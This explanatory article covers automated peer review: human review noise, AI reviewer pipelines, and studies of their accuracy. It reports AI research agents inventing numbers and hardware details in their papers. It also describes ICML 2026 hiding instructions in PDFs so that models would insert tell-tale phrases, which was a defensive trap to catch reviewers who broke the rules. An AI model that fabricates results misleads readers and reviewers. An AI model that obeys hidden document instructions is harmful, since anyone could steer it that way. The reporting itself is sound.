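# Automated peer review and AI agents that criticize other AI agents' research

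## What peer review does and how AI entered it

In peer review, independent experts examine a piece of research before a journal or conference publishes it. Automated peer review gives some or all of this work to an AI reviewer, a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) that reads a paper and returns criticisms and usually a score. Some AI reviewers also use tools such as web search. An AI author is an agent (a model that carries out many steps on its own) that does most of the work of a study and writes the paper. A paper can now go from an AI author to an AI reviewer with no person reading it in between. Whether that is good enough depends partly on what human peer review does and how well it does it.

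### From submission to decision

Most of the evidence on AI reviewers comes from machine learning, a field where conferences review full papers and a conference paper can count for as much as a journal article. Authors submit a paper with their names removed. The conference sends it to reviewers, usually three or more, who each score it and write a report on its strengths and weaknesses. The authors reply and the reviewers discuss. An area chair, the person who oversees the reviews of a batch of papers, then reads everything and recommends acceptance or rejection. More senior chairs look at borderline cases and make the final decisions. At a journal, an editor does the area chair's work, and the reports often have no numerical score.

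Most reviewers are volunteers, and there are not enough of them. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that submissions to the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026, when the conference needed 17,886 reviewers and 1,728 area chairs. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) points out that graduate students and junior researchers do much of this work.

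A peer review has four purposes. It should catch errors, such as a flawed proof, a missing control, or a conclusion that the data do not support. It should also judge importance, since a correct paper may still not merit a place at a conference that rejects three in four submissions. It gives the authors advice they can use whether or not the paper is accepted. Finally, it makes someone answerable for the assessment, though this purpose gets less attention. The authors may not know who the reviewer is, but the area chair does, and can ask the reviewer to defend a claim or can penalize careless reviewing.

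A single report can mix these jobs. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) splits reviews into "review items", each a single criticism of one aspect of a paper. In one of its examples, a reviewer of a physical-sciences paper objects that the authors left out a comparison with a common simulation method, and that the text misleads readers without it. The same reviewer then asks whether the authors would recommend a different method for harder cases, because that could be an important application. The first item is a correction and the second is mostly advice. A model could be good at one and poor at the other, and a single score for the whole review would hide the difference.

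### How often two committees agree

The best evidence on human reviewers comes from two experiments at NeurIPS, another of the large machine learning conferences. In 2014, its program chairs had two committees each review the same papers, about a tenth of the submissions, without seeing the other's reviews. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) gives the full results for the 166 papers that completed the process. Both committees accepted 22 papers, both rejected 101, and they disagreed on the other 43 (25.9%). Each committee accepted 43 or 44 papers, so switching committees would have changed about half of the accepted papers.

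The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment with 882 papers and did not tell the reviewers. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, found that the committees disagreed on 23.0% of papers, and that one committee rejected 50.6% of the papers the other had accepted. Committees that accepted papers by lottery at the same rate would have disagreed on 35.1% and rejected about 77% of each other's choices, so human review is better than chance by a fair margin. Some of the disagreement was mild, and the 23.0% fell to 16.0% when Beygelzimer and colleagues counted a near miss and a narrow acceptance as agreement. The committees agreed less on which papers to select for special presentation. They picked 29 and 25, with only three in common.

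Cortes and Lawrence traced much of the inconsistency to honest differences of opinion. They modelled the score that reviewer *j* gives paper *i* as a sum of three terms:

*score = f(i) + b(j) + e(i, j)*

Here *f* is the quality that all reviewers see in the paper, *b* is the reviewer's general habit of scoring high or low, and *e* is the reviewer's own opinion of that paper. The fitted variances were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. Once the chairs correct for harsh and generous scorers, about half of the variation in scores is opinion that the other reviewers do not share. Scores were related to later citations among rejected papers, but had no detectable relation to them among the 414 accepted papers for which the two chairs had data. If citations are a fair measure of a paper's worth, reviewers seem to have been better at spotting weak papers than at ranking good ones.

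More recent conferences have rarely had two committees review the same papers, but *The Review Lottery* (2026) uses observational data from 2017 to 2025 to estimate the noise in reviewing at ICLR, another large machine learning conference. Its simulated committees of three reviewers disagree about as often as real committees did at NeurIPS in 2021.

An AI reviewer's verdicts can differ from a committee's on a quarter of papers and still agree with them about as often as a second human committee's would. But agreement is a weak test of whether decisions are good. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that both accept papers according to the number of references. They would agree perfectly, and their decisions would be worthless. This is a concern with language models because asking the same model twice can easily produce consistent answers.

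### Four ways to use an AI reviewer

"AI peer review" can mean four quite different arrangements.

In one arrangement, AI helps a human reviewer, who still reads the paper and signs the report. In a trial at ICLR 2025, a model commented on reviews that people had already written. The trial covered more than 20,000 reviews, and Kim, Deng and colleagues cite its finding that 27% of the reviewers who received feedback revised their text. NeurIPS is trying a more interactive version in 2026. For each paper, it randomly assigns participating reviewers to work without AI, chat freely with a model, or chat with one under more structured guidance.

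In another, an AI reviewer adds a report to those of the human reviewers. The AAAI conference did this for every full paper in its 2026 main track. According to AAAI's instructions to reviewers, the AI review carries no rating or recommendation. EMNLP, a language-processing conference, is running a more cautious trial in which only the authors see the AI reviews, and only after they have answered the human ones.

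AI can also replace the human reviewers. Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for papers by AI authors, openly used AI for its first round of reviews. It also happens covertly, when a reviewer pastes a paper into a chatbot and submits the output as their own opinion, which the organizers then mistake for a human review.

Finally, an AI reviewer can be part of a research agent. This in-loop reviewer criticizes a draft, and the agent revises the paper or runs another experiment before any outsider sees it. Human authors can get similar feedback before submission from services such as CMU Paper Reviewer, which Kim, Yoon and colleagues built. This arrangement is the hardest to observe from outside, since the venue receives only the finished paper.

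The arrangements differ most in who is answerable for the review. A person who uses AI help still puts their name to it, but responsibility for the extra AI report at AAAI is less clear. AAAI's *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025) addresses who is responsible when an AI review is wrong or harmful by stating that people make all the decisions and that senior committee members must remove harmful content. This makes people responsible for the decision, but if a criticism is mistaken, there is no author to ask about it.

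### How many reviews AI already writes

The most quoted figure for AI-written reviews comes from ICLR 2026, which publishes its reviews. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, ran a detector over all of them and classified 15,899 as fully AI-generated. Emi also found some AI use, if only for editing, in more than half of the reviews. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), who reuse these labels in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, report that the conference had 75,800 reviews of 19,490 papers in total.

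Emi works for Pangram Labs, which sells the detector, so the accuracy figures come from an interested party. But when Emi ran the detector on ICLR reviews from 2022, which were almost certainly written by humans, it classified none of them as fully AI-generated, the most extreme of its five classes. The 21% therefore probably includes very few reviews written entirely by humans.

Reviews are harder to classify when the reviewer forms an opinion, writes rough notes and has a model turn them into prose. Old reviews contain no examples of this, so the 2022 check cannot show how often the detector puts such reviews in the top class. Kim, Deng and colleagues cite a test of five detectors on 50,156 reviews, in which the detectors often labelled human reviews as AI-written after a model had only polished them. The 21% is best read as an estimate of how many reviews have AI wording throughout. The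 share in which AI also supplied the judgment could be much lower. ICLR allowed reviewers to use language models that year if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the output, so the 21% is not a count of broken rules either.

### The ICML 2026 ban and experiment

ICML 2026 offers better evidence, because its organizers set a trap for reviewers who broke its rules on language models and also ran a randomized trial. The conference had a conservative policy, which banned reviewers from using language models, and a permissive one. The permissive policy let reviewers use a model to understand the paper and related work and to polish their own writing, but not to assess the paper, list its weaknesses or draft the review. Authors could insist on the conservative policy, and 29.4% did. Reviewers also stated a preference, and none who insisted on the permissive policy were assigned to the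 conservative one.

To enforce the ban, the organizers hid instructions in each PDF that a model would read but a person would not see. The instructions told the model to include in its review two phrases drawn at random from a list of 170,000. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, report that 795 reviews by 506 reviewers contained the planted phrases, and that a person checked every case. Of these reviewers, 398 were reciprocal reviewers, who had to review other people's papers as a condition of submitting their own. ICML rejected the 497 papers they had submitted, about 2% of all submissions, without further review.

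The 795 reviews are around 1.5% of those under the ban, and the real rate of violation was surely much higher. The trap only works on someone who gives the PDF to a model and copies its answer, and it was publicly known for almost the whole review period. Kim, Deng and colleagues later surveyed the reviewers anonymously, and 22.5% of respondents under the ban said they had used a language model anyway. The survey left out the people ICML had caught, and it over-represented reviewers who had won awards for good work. Many respondents blamed the workload or said they were unsure what was allowed.

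Kim, Deng and colleagues tested whether the choice of policy affected papers' outcomes. They took the 16,877 papers whose authors had agreed to either policy and moved a random tenth of them to the conservative one (the ban). The acceptance rate was 27.0% under the ban and 26.5% under the permissive policy, and average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 on a six-point scale. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7% longer, and area chairs rated them very slightly higher, perhaps because of their length. A second comparison randomized the reviewers and covered 940 papers with reviews from both groups. The average difference in score was 0.002 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.07 to +0.07.

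The trial cannot rule out an effect of AI help on scores, because it randomized the rule, and the rule only partly changed behaviour. Among the randomized reviewers, Pangram's detector classed 48.2% of reviews as human-written under the ban and 35.4% under the permissive policy, a gap of about 13 reviews in 100. If AI had moved the scores in those 13 by half a point each, the overall average would have shifted by less than 0.07, which the trial could not have distinguished from zero. The survey suggests a much bigger gap in use, 22.5% against 91.5%. With a gap that large, even an effect of a tenth of a point would be near the largest consistent with the trial's results. But many respondents had chosen their own policy, so the survey comparison is not randomized.

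The trial also provides little evidence about AI as a replacement for human judgment, because both policies prohibited that use. Even so, 36.5% of reviewers under the permissive policy admitted to at least one forbidden use, such as having the model suggest criticisms or draft part of the review. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, that allowing limited help, with the compliance a program chair can realistically expect, did not noticeably change which papers ICML accepted.

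### What the rules say now

Venues have no common rule on the use of AI in peer review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues, 2026) collected the policies of 111 leading venues in May 2026 and found that medical journals are much stricter than AI conferences.

| Policy on AI use by reviewers | AI conferences (63) | Medical journals (48) |
|---|---|---|
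| Prohibited | 13 | 28 |
| Some uses allowed | 32 | 18 |
| Venue itself uses AI in reviewing | 1 | 1 |
| No policy | 17 | 1 |

Of the 18 journals that allow some use of AI, 15 forbid reviewers to upload the manuscript, which rules out most of what an AI reviewer could do. Researchers are split. In the ICML survey, 53.9% of respondents favoured a trial of clearly labelled AI reviews alongside human ones, while 29.9% opposed any such reviews. Many of those in favour gave only qualified support, since the more popular version of the trial was one that authors could opt into.

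The rules published so far for 2027 tend to let reviewers use AI if they disclose it. QIP's *Policy for AI in Reviewing*, for a physics conference, lets reviewers use AI as an aid if they evaluate the submission personally, verify any AI analysis they rely on and report what they used. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* also says that reviewers who let a model generate or edit any part of a review must submit their original, self-written assessment and their exchanges with the model. An area chair can then compare the final review with these records, which a disclosure box alone would not allow. The policy still relies on honesty, because a reviewer willing to hide AI use can leave the box empty or have a model write the "original" as well.

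## How a single AI reviewer works

In most AI reviewers, software extracts the text of a paper, a language model reviews it by following a prompt, and a rule turns the model's output into a decision. A well-documented early example is the reviewer in the AI Scientist, a system from the company Sakana AI and several universities that automates machine learning research from idea to finished paper. In *The AI Scientist*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024) describe each step of this reviewer and test how much some of the steps help.

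### From PDF to verdict

An AI reviewer first converts the paper's PDF into plain text. The AI Scientist's reviewer does this with a standard software library and gives only the text to its language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, so the model cannot see the figures. If a paper's main evidence is a plot, the model has to rely on the paper's written description of it.

The prompt contains this text and the NeurIPS review form, which serves as a rubric. Following the form, the model writes a summary, strengths, weaknesses and questions for the authors. It then scores qualities such as soundness and clarity, gives an overall score out of 10, and recommends accepting or rejecting the paper. Every answer goes in a named field so that a program can read the scores.

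The prompt also includes an example review, which shows the model how much to write and how to score. Adding it raised accuracy by about two percentage points. However, the model may also copy details from the example into its own review. In one review that Lu and colleagues print, the model criticizes the paper for not explaining an "autoencoder aggregator". The code for that paper's network has no such component, so the phrase may have come from the example.

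The model then drafts a review and rereads and revises it for up to five rounds, which added another two points. Revision brings in no new evidence, so it is probably better at fixing vague criticisms than at catching the model's misreadings. The whole process is repeated to produce five reviews, which the same model combines after being told to act as an area chair. Lu and colleagues found that combining reviews made the scores steadier but not much more accurate. Each review cost $0.25 to $0.50.

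### Setting the acceptance threshold

The last step is to decide which papers to accept. Following the model's own recommendation worked badly when Lu and colleagues compared it with ICLR's decisions on 500 papers from 2022. GPT-4o rejected 76% of the papers that ICLR had accepted, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted nearly every paper.

Lu and colleagues therefore ignored the recommendation and accepted every paper whose overall score reached a fixed threshold. For GPT-4o they chose 6, which means "weak accept" on the form and is roughly the average score of accepted papers. Sonnet gave higher scores, so its threshold was 8.

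| Reviewer | Share of rejected papers it accepts | Share of accepted papers it rejects | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, own recommendation | 4% | 76% | 60% |
| GPT-4o, threshold of 6 | 31% | 39% | 65% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, own recommendation | 95% | 0% | 52% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, threshold of 8 | 20% | 61% | 59% |
| Second human committee (NeurIPS 2021) | 17% | 52% | 66% |

Balanced accuracy corrects for the fact that most papers in the sample were rejections:

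*balanced accuracy = 1 − (share of rejected papers accepted + share of accepted papers rejected) / 2*

A reviewer that rejected everything would agree with ICLR on 59% of these papers, but its balanced accuracy would be only 50%.

A threshold cannot change how the model ranks papers. If the model scores a weak paper above a strong one, no threshold will accept the strong paper and reject the weak one. The right threshold also depends on the model, the prompt and the conference, so it needs recalibrating when any of them changes. A fair test of the threshold requires papers that were not used to choose it.

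### Near-human accuracy and an independent test

Lu and colleagues described their 65% as near-human because human reviewers scored 66%. But the human figure comes from the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, which covered different papers at a different conference. Judging from the error rates, ICLR had rejected roughly four in ten of the papers that the calibrated reviewer accepted.

Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, ran the reviewer on ten human-written papers, of which human reviewers had accepted five and rejected five. The AI reviewer rejected nine. The only paper it accepted was one that the human reviewers had turned down. (Beel and colleagues write that the nine included four accepted papers, but their other figures imply that it was all five.)

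This result is close to what Lu and colleagues' own table predicts for a reviewer without a threshold, so it is weaker evidence against the near-human claim than it looks. Among ten such papers, one would expect eight or nine rejections using GPT-4o's own recommendations, and five or six using a threshold of 6. Beel and colleagues appear to have used the recommendations without applying a threshold. Their test mostly shows what a user gets without calibration, and ten papers are too few to establish much else.

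Their second, more damaging finding was that the reviewer identified none of the serious flaws they had found in the seven papers the AI Scientist had written for them. It did reject all seven, which they thought was the right verdict. One experiment was meant to compare four settings of a parameter, but its code used the same setting throughout. Four of the papers contained wrong or invented numbers. The reviewer did make some fair points, for example that the work relied on a single small dataset.

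Sakana and its collaborators have since replaced this reviewer with the Automated Reviewer, which keeps the NeurIPS form, the five reviews and the area-chair step (Lu, Lu et al., 2026, *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*). They tested it on 1,000 papers from 2017 to 2024, whose decisions the model may have seen during training, and separately on papers from 2025, after its training data ended. Balanced accuracy was 69% on the older papers and 66% on the newer ones. The drop is within the margin of error, so memorized decisions probably explain little of the result.

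The new reviewer is more lenient than a human committee. On the 2025 papers, it accepted 52% of those that ICLR had rejected and rejected 17% of those that ICLR had accepted. The second human committee accepted only 17% of the papers that the first had rejected, and rejected 52% of those it had accepted. Both have a balanced accuracy of 66%, but a conference that wants to keep weak papers out would find the AI reviewer much less useful.

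### Training a reviewer to judge soundness

In *PaperCritic*, Ryu, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a small model only to find reasons to doubt a paper's main claims, rather than to predict a verdict. They judge its output one review item at a time. An item is "sound" if its premises are correct, according to the paper or to knowledge in the field. It is "substantive" if it raises a moderate or significant concern that a main claim, or the central evidence for it, may not hold. A correct complaint about a typo would be sound but not substantive.

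The training data contain about 23,000 items from human and AI reviews of 989 ICLR submissions. GPT-5.4, a newer OpenAI model, labelled 45% of them unsound and only 27% both sound and substantive. On a sample of 226 items, its labels agreed with those of three experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other.

Ryu and colleagues first trained the model to imitate the good items. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes reviews and training favours those that earn a high reward. The reward combines two quantities:

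*precision = sound and substantive items in the review / all items in the review*

*recall = known good concerns the review covers / all known good concerns*

*reward = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)*

The reward uses the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, to stop the model from taking shortcuts. When Ryu and colleagues removed recall from the reward, precision rose to 65%, but the reviews covered only 10% of the known concerns. When they removed the soundness check, precision fell to 13%.

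On 100 test papers, PaperCritic averaged an F1 of 45.1, while Claude Opus 5, a far more powerful general model, averaged 39.1. Opus found more of the known concerns (74% versus 51%), but only 29% of its items were sound and substantive, compared with 47% of PaperCritic's. An author who wants every possible objection might still prefer Opus, while an area chair with little time to check false alarms might prefer PaperCritic.

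The comparison is somewhat biased towards PaperCritic, because GPT-5.4 both labelled the training data and graded the test, and the rival models had not been trained on GPT-5.4's standards. PaperCritic's lead grew when a Google model did the grading, which is reassuring, although the list of known concerns still depended on GPT-5.4's labels. Experts preferred PaperCritic's reviews to those of another leading model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on five of seven papers, but that is too small a sample to show much.

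PaperCritic does not assess novelty or recommend a decision. Ryu and colleagues also removed training items that cited outside work, so PaperCritic judges a paper almost entirely from the paper's own text.

### What the manuscript leaves out

A reviewer who sees only the manuscript can check whether it contradicts itself. For example, one AI Scientist paper that Lu and colleagues examined in 2024 reported a "3.3% improvement" where the error had risen from 0.090 to 0.093, which a careful reader could catch. But the paper also named the wrong type of computer chip, and nothing in the manuscript could have revealed this. The AI author had no information about which chips it was running on, so it made up an answer. The paper's network also had a layer meant to expand each data point from two numbers to four, but the code used only two of the four. Lu and colleagues found this flaw from the code.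 By their account, the AI reviewer only partly caught it, by asking for more detail about that step.

An AI reviewer that reads only the manuscript cannot verify that the reported numbers came from the experiments, or that the code does what the methods section describes. It also cannot tell how many other experiments the authors ran and left out, or whether they chose their hypothesis before seeing the results. *Review the Code, Not the Story* (2026) describes the manuscript as a narrative that the author controls. Human reviewers usually work under the same limits, and a smarter model would not remove them, because the missing information is not in the text.

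### Reviewers that open the code and search the literature

One response is to give the reviewer more material. Kim, Yoon and colleagues tested AI reviewers on 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. These reviewers are agents that can open a paper's supplementary files and figures, run commands and search the web. They can also read the paper's code, which was available for 74% of the papers. Each reviewer returns at most five review items and must support each with quotations from the paper, the code or an outside source.

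One of these items concerns the physical-sciences paper whose human reviewer asked for a comparison with a common simulation method. The paper's method repeatedly solves an equation, and this step can fail when the examples the method has learned from are too similar. The AI reviewer quoted the line of code that solves the equation and pointed out that it has no safeguard against this failure. It then ran a small version of the code on a deliberately difficult case, got an error, and quoted a warning about this kind of failure from the software's documentation.

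A reviewer with only the manuscript could have suspected this weakness but could not have shown that the code had no protection against it. However, the AI reviewer constructed the difficult case itself, so its test shows that the code can fail but not whether it failed in any run that the paper reports. Access to more files also gives the model more to misread. Kim, Yoon and colleagues found that losing track of material across long papers and supplements was one of the three main causes of incorrect items.

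*FactReview* (2026) describes a stricter order, in which the system checks claims against the literature and by running code before it writes any of the review. The reviewer in *AppliedScientist* (2026) searches an index of more than a million papers, and a helper model reads the relevant ones in full to answer specific questions. The search excludes anything published less than three months before the submission date, because otherwise the reviewer criticizes authors for not citing work that did not yet exist.

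### Reviewers inside the research agent

An in-loop reviewer can have even better access, because the agent that did the research can hand over everything it recorded, but not every system uses this opportunity. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025) describes a research agent that revises its paper in response to comments from GPT-4o reviewers. The reviewers point out problems such as an unclear methods section or missing parameters after the experiments are over, so the agent mainly improves the writing. Miyai and colleagues also checked papers that a separate AI reviewer had scored, and found that some of the higher-scoring ones contained more invented numbers and claims.

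*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, October 2026) reports five runs in which an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose a research question, did the study on a laptop and wrote it up. The in-loop reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, received the first draft along with the agent's plans, code and logs. It reran the analysis and checked that the plans came before the results. The research agent then had two hours to respond.

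The reviewer reproduced the reported numbers in all five drafts, and its most important findings were about interpretation. One study tested whether satellite data helped to match similar wetlands. The agent's planned control repeated the analysis with shuffled satellite data, which produced changes as large as the real data did. The abstract still presented the effect as a finding, contrary to a rule the agent had set before seeing the results. After the review, the agent wrote that it had not established any such effect. Someone with only the abstract and a selective account of the results could easily have missed the problem. Fujimura also cites earlier work by Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, who found that problems such as selective reporting are far easier to detect from logs and code than from the final paper.

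Across the five runs, the agent fully adopted 29 of the reviewer's 40 findings and partly adopted the other 11. The in-loop reviewer did not see the final versions. Two outside AI reviewers, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Meta's Muse Wonder, then assessed the final papers twice each. They could search the web but had no access to the records. The average scores, out of 5, were:

| Quality | In-loop reviewer (Claude Opus 5.5) | Gemini 4 Argon | Muse Wonder |
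|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiability | 5.0 | 4.3 | 2.8 |
| Correctness | 3.6 | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| Novelty | 2.6 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Generality | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Usefulness | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| Clarity | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.0 |

The in-loop reviewer does not seem to have been generally lenient, since it gave the lowest scores for correctness. Verifiability is the only quality it scored higher than both outside reviewers did, as one would expect if the records made the difference. It had rerun the analysis, while the outside reviewers could only judge whether the analysis looked as though it could be rerun from the paper.

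But the reviewers were also different models, and that alone could explain much of the gap. Gemini and Muse scored the same papers 1.5 points apart on verifiability, about twice the gap between Gemini and the in-loop reviewer. The in-loop reviewer also scored first drafts, while the outside reviewers scored revised papers. Revision probably did not make the papers harder to verify, but may explain why the outside reviewers scored correctness higher.

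Even a perfect verifiability score doesn't rule out wrong results, because the reviewer reran the agent's own code, and a bug in that code would have produced the same wrong number again. No human has yet evaluated the five papers. Claude Opus 5.5 also drafted the article that reports the study, although scripts generated the numbers in its tables. A cleaner experiment would have one model review the same version of each paper twice, once with the records and once without.

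## Matching human verdicts and finding real errors

An agreement test compares an AI reviewer's scores or recommendations with those of human reviewers. An accuracy test checks the AI's criticisms against the paper itself, to see whether they are true and important and whether the AI found the errors that are there. Agreement is much easier to measure, because conferences such as ICLR publish their scores and decisions. Measuring accuracy takes either an expert in the subfield or a paper with errors the tester already knows about.

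A reviewer can pass either test and fail the other. The AI Scientist's reviewer gave what Beel and colleagues considered the right verdict on all seven AI-written papers but missed their serious flaws. The opposite can also happen. In Kim, Yoon and colleagues' study of *Nature*-family papers, GPT-5.2 pointed out that a quantum physics paper's main formula treats electrons of opposite spin separately, while its algorithm multiplies two identical terms, so a reader cannot tell which version the authors ran. No human reviewer had raised this, and the journal published the paper. If GPT-5.2 had recommended rejection because of this correct criticism, it would have failed an agreement test.

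### Agreement with human scores and decisions

For ICLR 2026 papers, Baumann and colleagues report a correlation of only 0.15 between AI and human scores, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one. For comparison, Cortes and Lawrence's model of NeurIPS scores implies a correlation of about 0.5 between two human reviewers of the same paper. However, the 0.15 seems to come from just the 60 papers that Baumann and colleagues gave to their own AI reviewers, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.4.

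Their larger comparison covers 8,015 papers that had at least one human review and at least one that Pangram's detector classed as fully AI-generated. For each paper they averaged the two kinds of score separately, then measured how well each average predicted ICLR's decision. Their measure was the AUC (area under the curve). If you pick one accepted and one rejected paper at random, then

*AUC = probability that the accepted paper has the higher score + ½ × probability of a tie*

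An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every accepted paper scored above every rejected one. Unlike balanced accuracy, the AUC needs no acceptance threshold, so leniency doesn't lower a reviewer's AUC as long as the reviewer ranks the papers correctly. The averaged human scores had an AUC of 0.822, and the averaged AI scores had an AUC of 0.710.

This probably overstates the human advantage. Area chairs read the human scores before making their recommendations, so those scores influenced the decisions they are used to predict. Area chairs also saw the AI-written reviews, but may have given less weight to reviews that looked machine-made. ICLR papers had about four reviews each, so most papers in this comparison probably had two or three human reviews and only one AI review. This favors the human scores, because an average of several scores is less noisy than a single score.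 The AI scores may also partly reflect human judgment, since a reviewer could have chosen the score and used a model only to write the text. A cleaner test would compare one human score and one AI score with the decision of a committee that had seen neither.

Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, ran a more controlled comparison. They chose 300 ICLR 2026 papers on similar topics: 100 rejected, 100 accepted as posters and 100 selected for talks. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each reviewed every paper once, without web access. All three scored the accepted papers higher than the rejected ones, with medians of 6 versus 4 for GPT and Claude, and 8 versus 6 for Gemini. But none reliably scored the talks above the posters, while the median human scores were 6.5 for talks and 5.33 for posters.

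The failure to identify which papers got talks is less serious than it seems. Human committees barely agree on this either, as the 2021 NeurIPS experiment showed, and the human scores at ICLR helped determine which papers were chosen.

The models' success with accepted and rejected papers may also be less impressive than it looks, because they may have been comparing revised papers with unrevised ones. Alharbi (2026) points out in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* that the public PDF of a rejected ICLR 2026 paper is the version reviewers saw, while the PDF of an accepted paper is the final version, which the authors could improve in response to the reviews. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez removed the visible signs of the decision from their PDFs, but this would not undo the revisions. The original versions of accepted papers are hard to find afterwards. Alharbi searched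 the Internet Archive for them and recovered only 16.

AI and human reviewers also write about different things. In Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez's sample, the models' reviews more often criticized missing comparisons with other methods, and human reviews more often criticized computing costs. Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Imitation* that their AI reviewer's comments focused on whether results were valid, while human reviewers paid more attention to clarity and novelty. Such differences would lower agreement even if every criticism were correct.

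### Scientists check the criticisms one by one

Kim, Yoon and colleagues tested accuracy by having 45 scientists rate 2,960 individual criticisms from human and AI reviews of the 82 papers. The scientists spent 469 hours on the ratings, and each worked on papers from their own subfield. Every paper had public reviews and a public copy of the manuscript from before the review, so the AI reviewers read the same version as the human reviewers. This avoids the problem Alharbi found at ICLR.

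The scientists rated each item on up to three criteria:

- **Correctness:** the problem exists in the paper, and the item states it clearly.
- **Significance** (only for correct items): 2 if fixing the problem would meaningfully improve the paper, 1 if the point is marginal, such as a typo, and 0 if the review would be better without it.
- **Sufficiency of evidence** (only for correct items with a significance of at least 1): the quotations or references given are enough to support the point.

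An item is "fully positive" if it is correct, has a significance of 2 and comes with enough evidence. For each paper, the scientist also picked the best and worst of the human reviewers. The averages across papers were:

| Reviewer | Correct | Significance (0–2) | Enough evidence | Fully positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
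| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

The AI reviewers made more false criticisms than the best human reviewer, but their correct criticisms were more often important. For GPT-5.2, the greater importance outweighed the extra errors, giving it a statistically significant lead over the best human in fully positive items (95% confidence interval 3 to 20 points). Claude and Gemini did not differ significantly from the best human.

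The fully positive rate measures the average quality of an item, which favours a reviewer who makes only a few strong points. The AI reviewers were limited to five items and averaged 4.2. Human reviewers had no limit and averaged 8.8, and a careful reviewer who also lists typos lowers their own rate. In total, the top-rated human reviewers earned 544 fully positive ratings and GPT-5.2 earned 259, so an author who wants as much good advice as possible would still do better with the best human reviewer. Similarly, when the scientists judged whole reviews, they rated GPT-5.2's at least as good as the top-rated human's in 48.6% of cases and preferred the human's in the rest.

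The comparison on evidence is also a little unfair to the human reviewers, because only the AI reviewers had to quote support for every point. The format made the AI reviews easy to recognize, which could have biased the ratings in either direction.

The scientists often disagreed with each other too. On 27 of the papers, a second scientist rated the same items, and the two agreed about correctness 85.8% of the time. Because most items are correct, two people assigning "correct" and "incorrect" at random in the same proportions would have agreed about 80% of the time. On significance, the scientists gave the same rating to only 59.9% of items. The averages over 82 papers are still informative, except where reviewers differ by only a few points.

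### What AI reviewers get wrong

The scientists also wrote comments, 260 of which described a weakness of an AI reviewer. The most common complaint (54 comments) was that the reviewer did not know the field's norms. For example, GPT-5.2 criticized a particle physics paper from CERN because the authors had not published all the settings needed to reproduce the analysis. The scientist replied that this was true but irrelevant, since CERN collaborations keep such material internal and nobody expects them to publish it. Another 46 comments described demands that were too harsh or outside the paper's scope.

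In 37 comments, scientists objected that the AI reviewer had called something missing when it was in the paper. Claude Opus 4.5 claimed that a paper on future air pollution in China had not corrected for a well-known bias in climate models. The paper gives an equation for this correction and explains it over several lines. This kind of error wastes an author's time but is easy to rebut. A demand that breaks a field's norms may be harder for an area chair to dismiss, because it sounds reasonable to anyone outside the field.

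The scientists most often praised the AI reviewers for checking statistics and methods (45 comments) and reading the code (28 comments). One scientist was impressed that GPT-5.2 had compared a quantum physics paper's formulas with its code, and said they didn't regularly do this because it takes so long. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' items were points that no human reviewer had made.

### Planting errors in real papers

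This study shows how often an AI reviewer's criticisms are right, but not how many errors the reviewer misses, because nobody knows how many errors the 82 papers contain. To measure missed errors, researchers insert errors into a paper and check whether the reviewer reports them.

The most detailed test of this kind comes from Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*. They took 15 astrophysics and 15 machine learning preprints that were too recent to be in any of the models' training data. They kept one clean copy of each paper and made three copies with four errors each, one error of each type:

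- **Citations:** a sentence misreports the work it cites. One paper correctly called a well-known limit on the energy of cosmic rays an upper bound, and the altered copy called it a lower bound.
- **Numbers:** two figures in the paper conflict. One altered abstract mentions 140 dwarf galaxies, while the paper lists 14.
- **Mathematics:** a formula is wrong, for example because it multiplies terms that it should add.
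- **General issues:** these range from typos to claims about "preliminary checks" that appear nowhere else in the paper.

Each type of error appears three times across the three altered copies, once in a subtle form, once in a clear form and once in a blatant form. A language model proposed each change, and a program confirmed that the change altered exactly one passage and that the paper still compiled. One paper had too few equations for the mathematical errors, so the total was 357.

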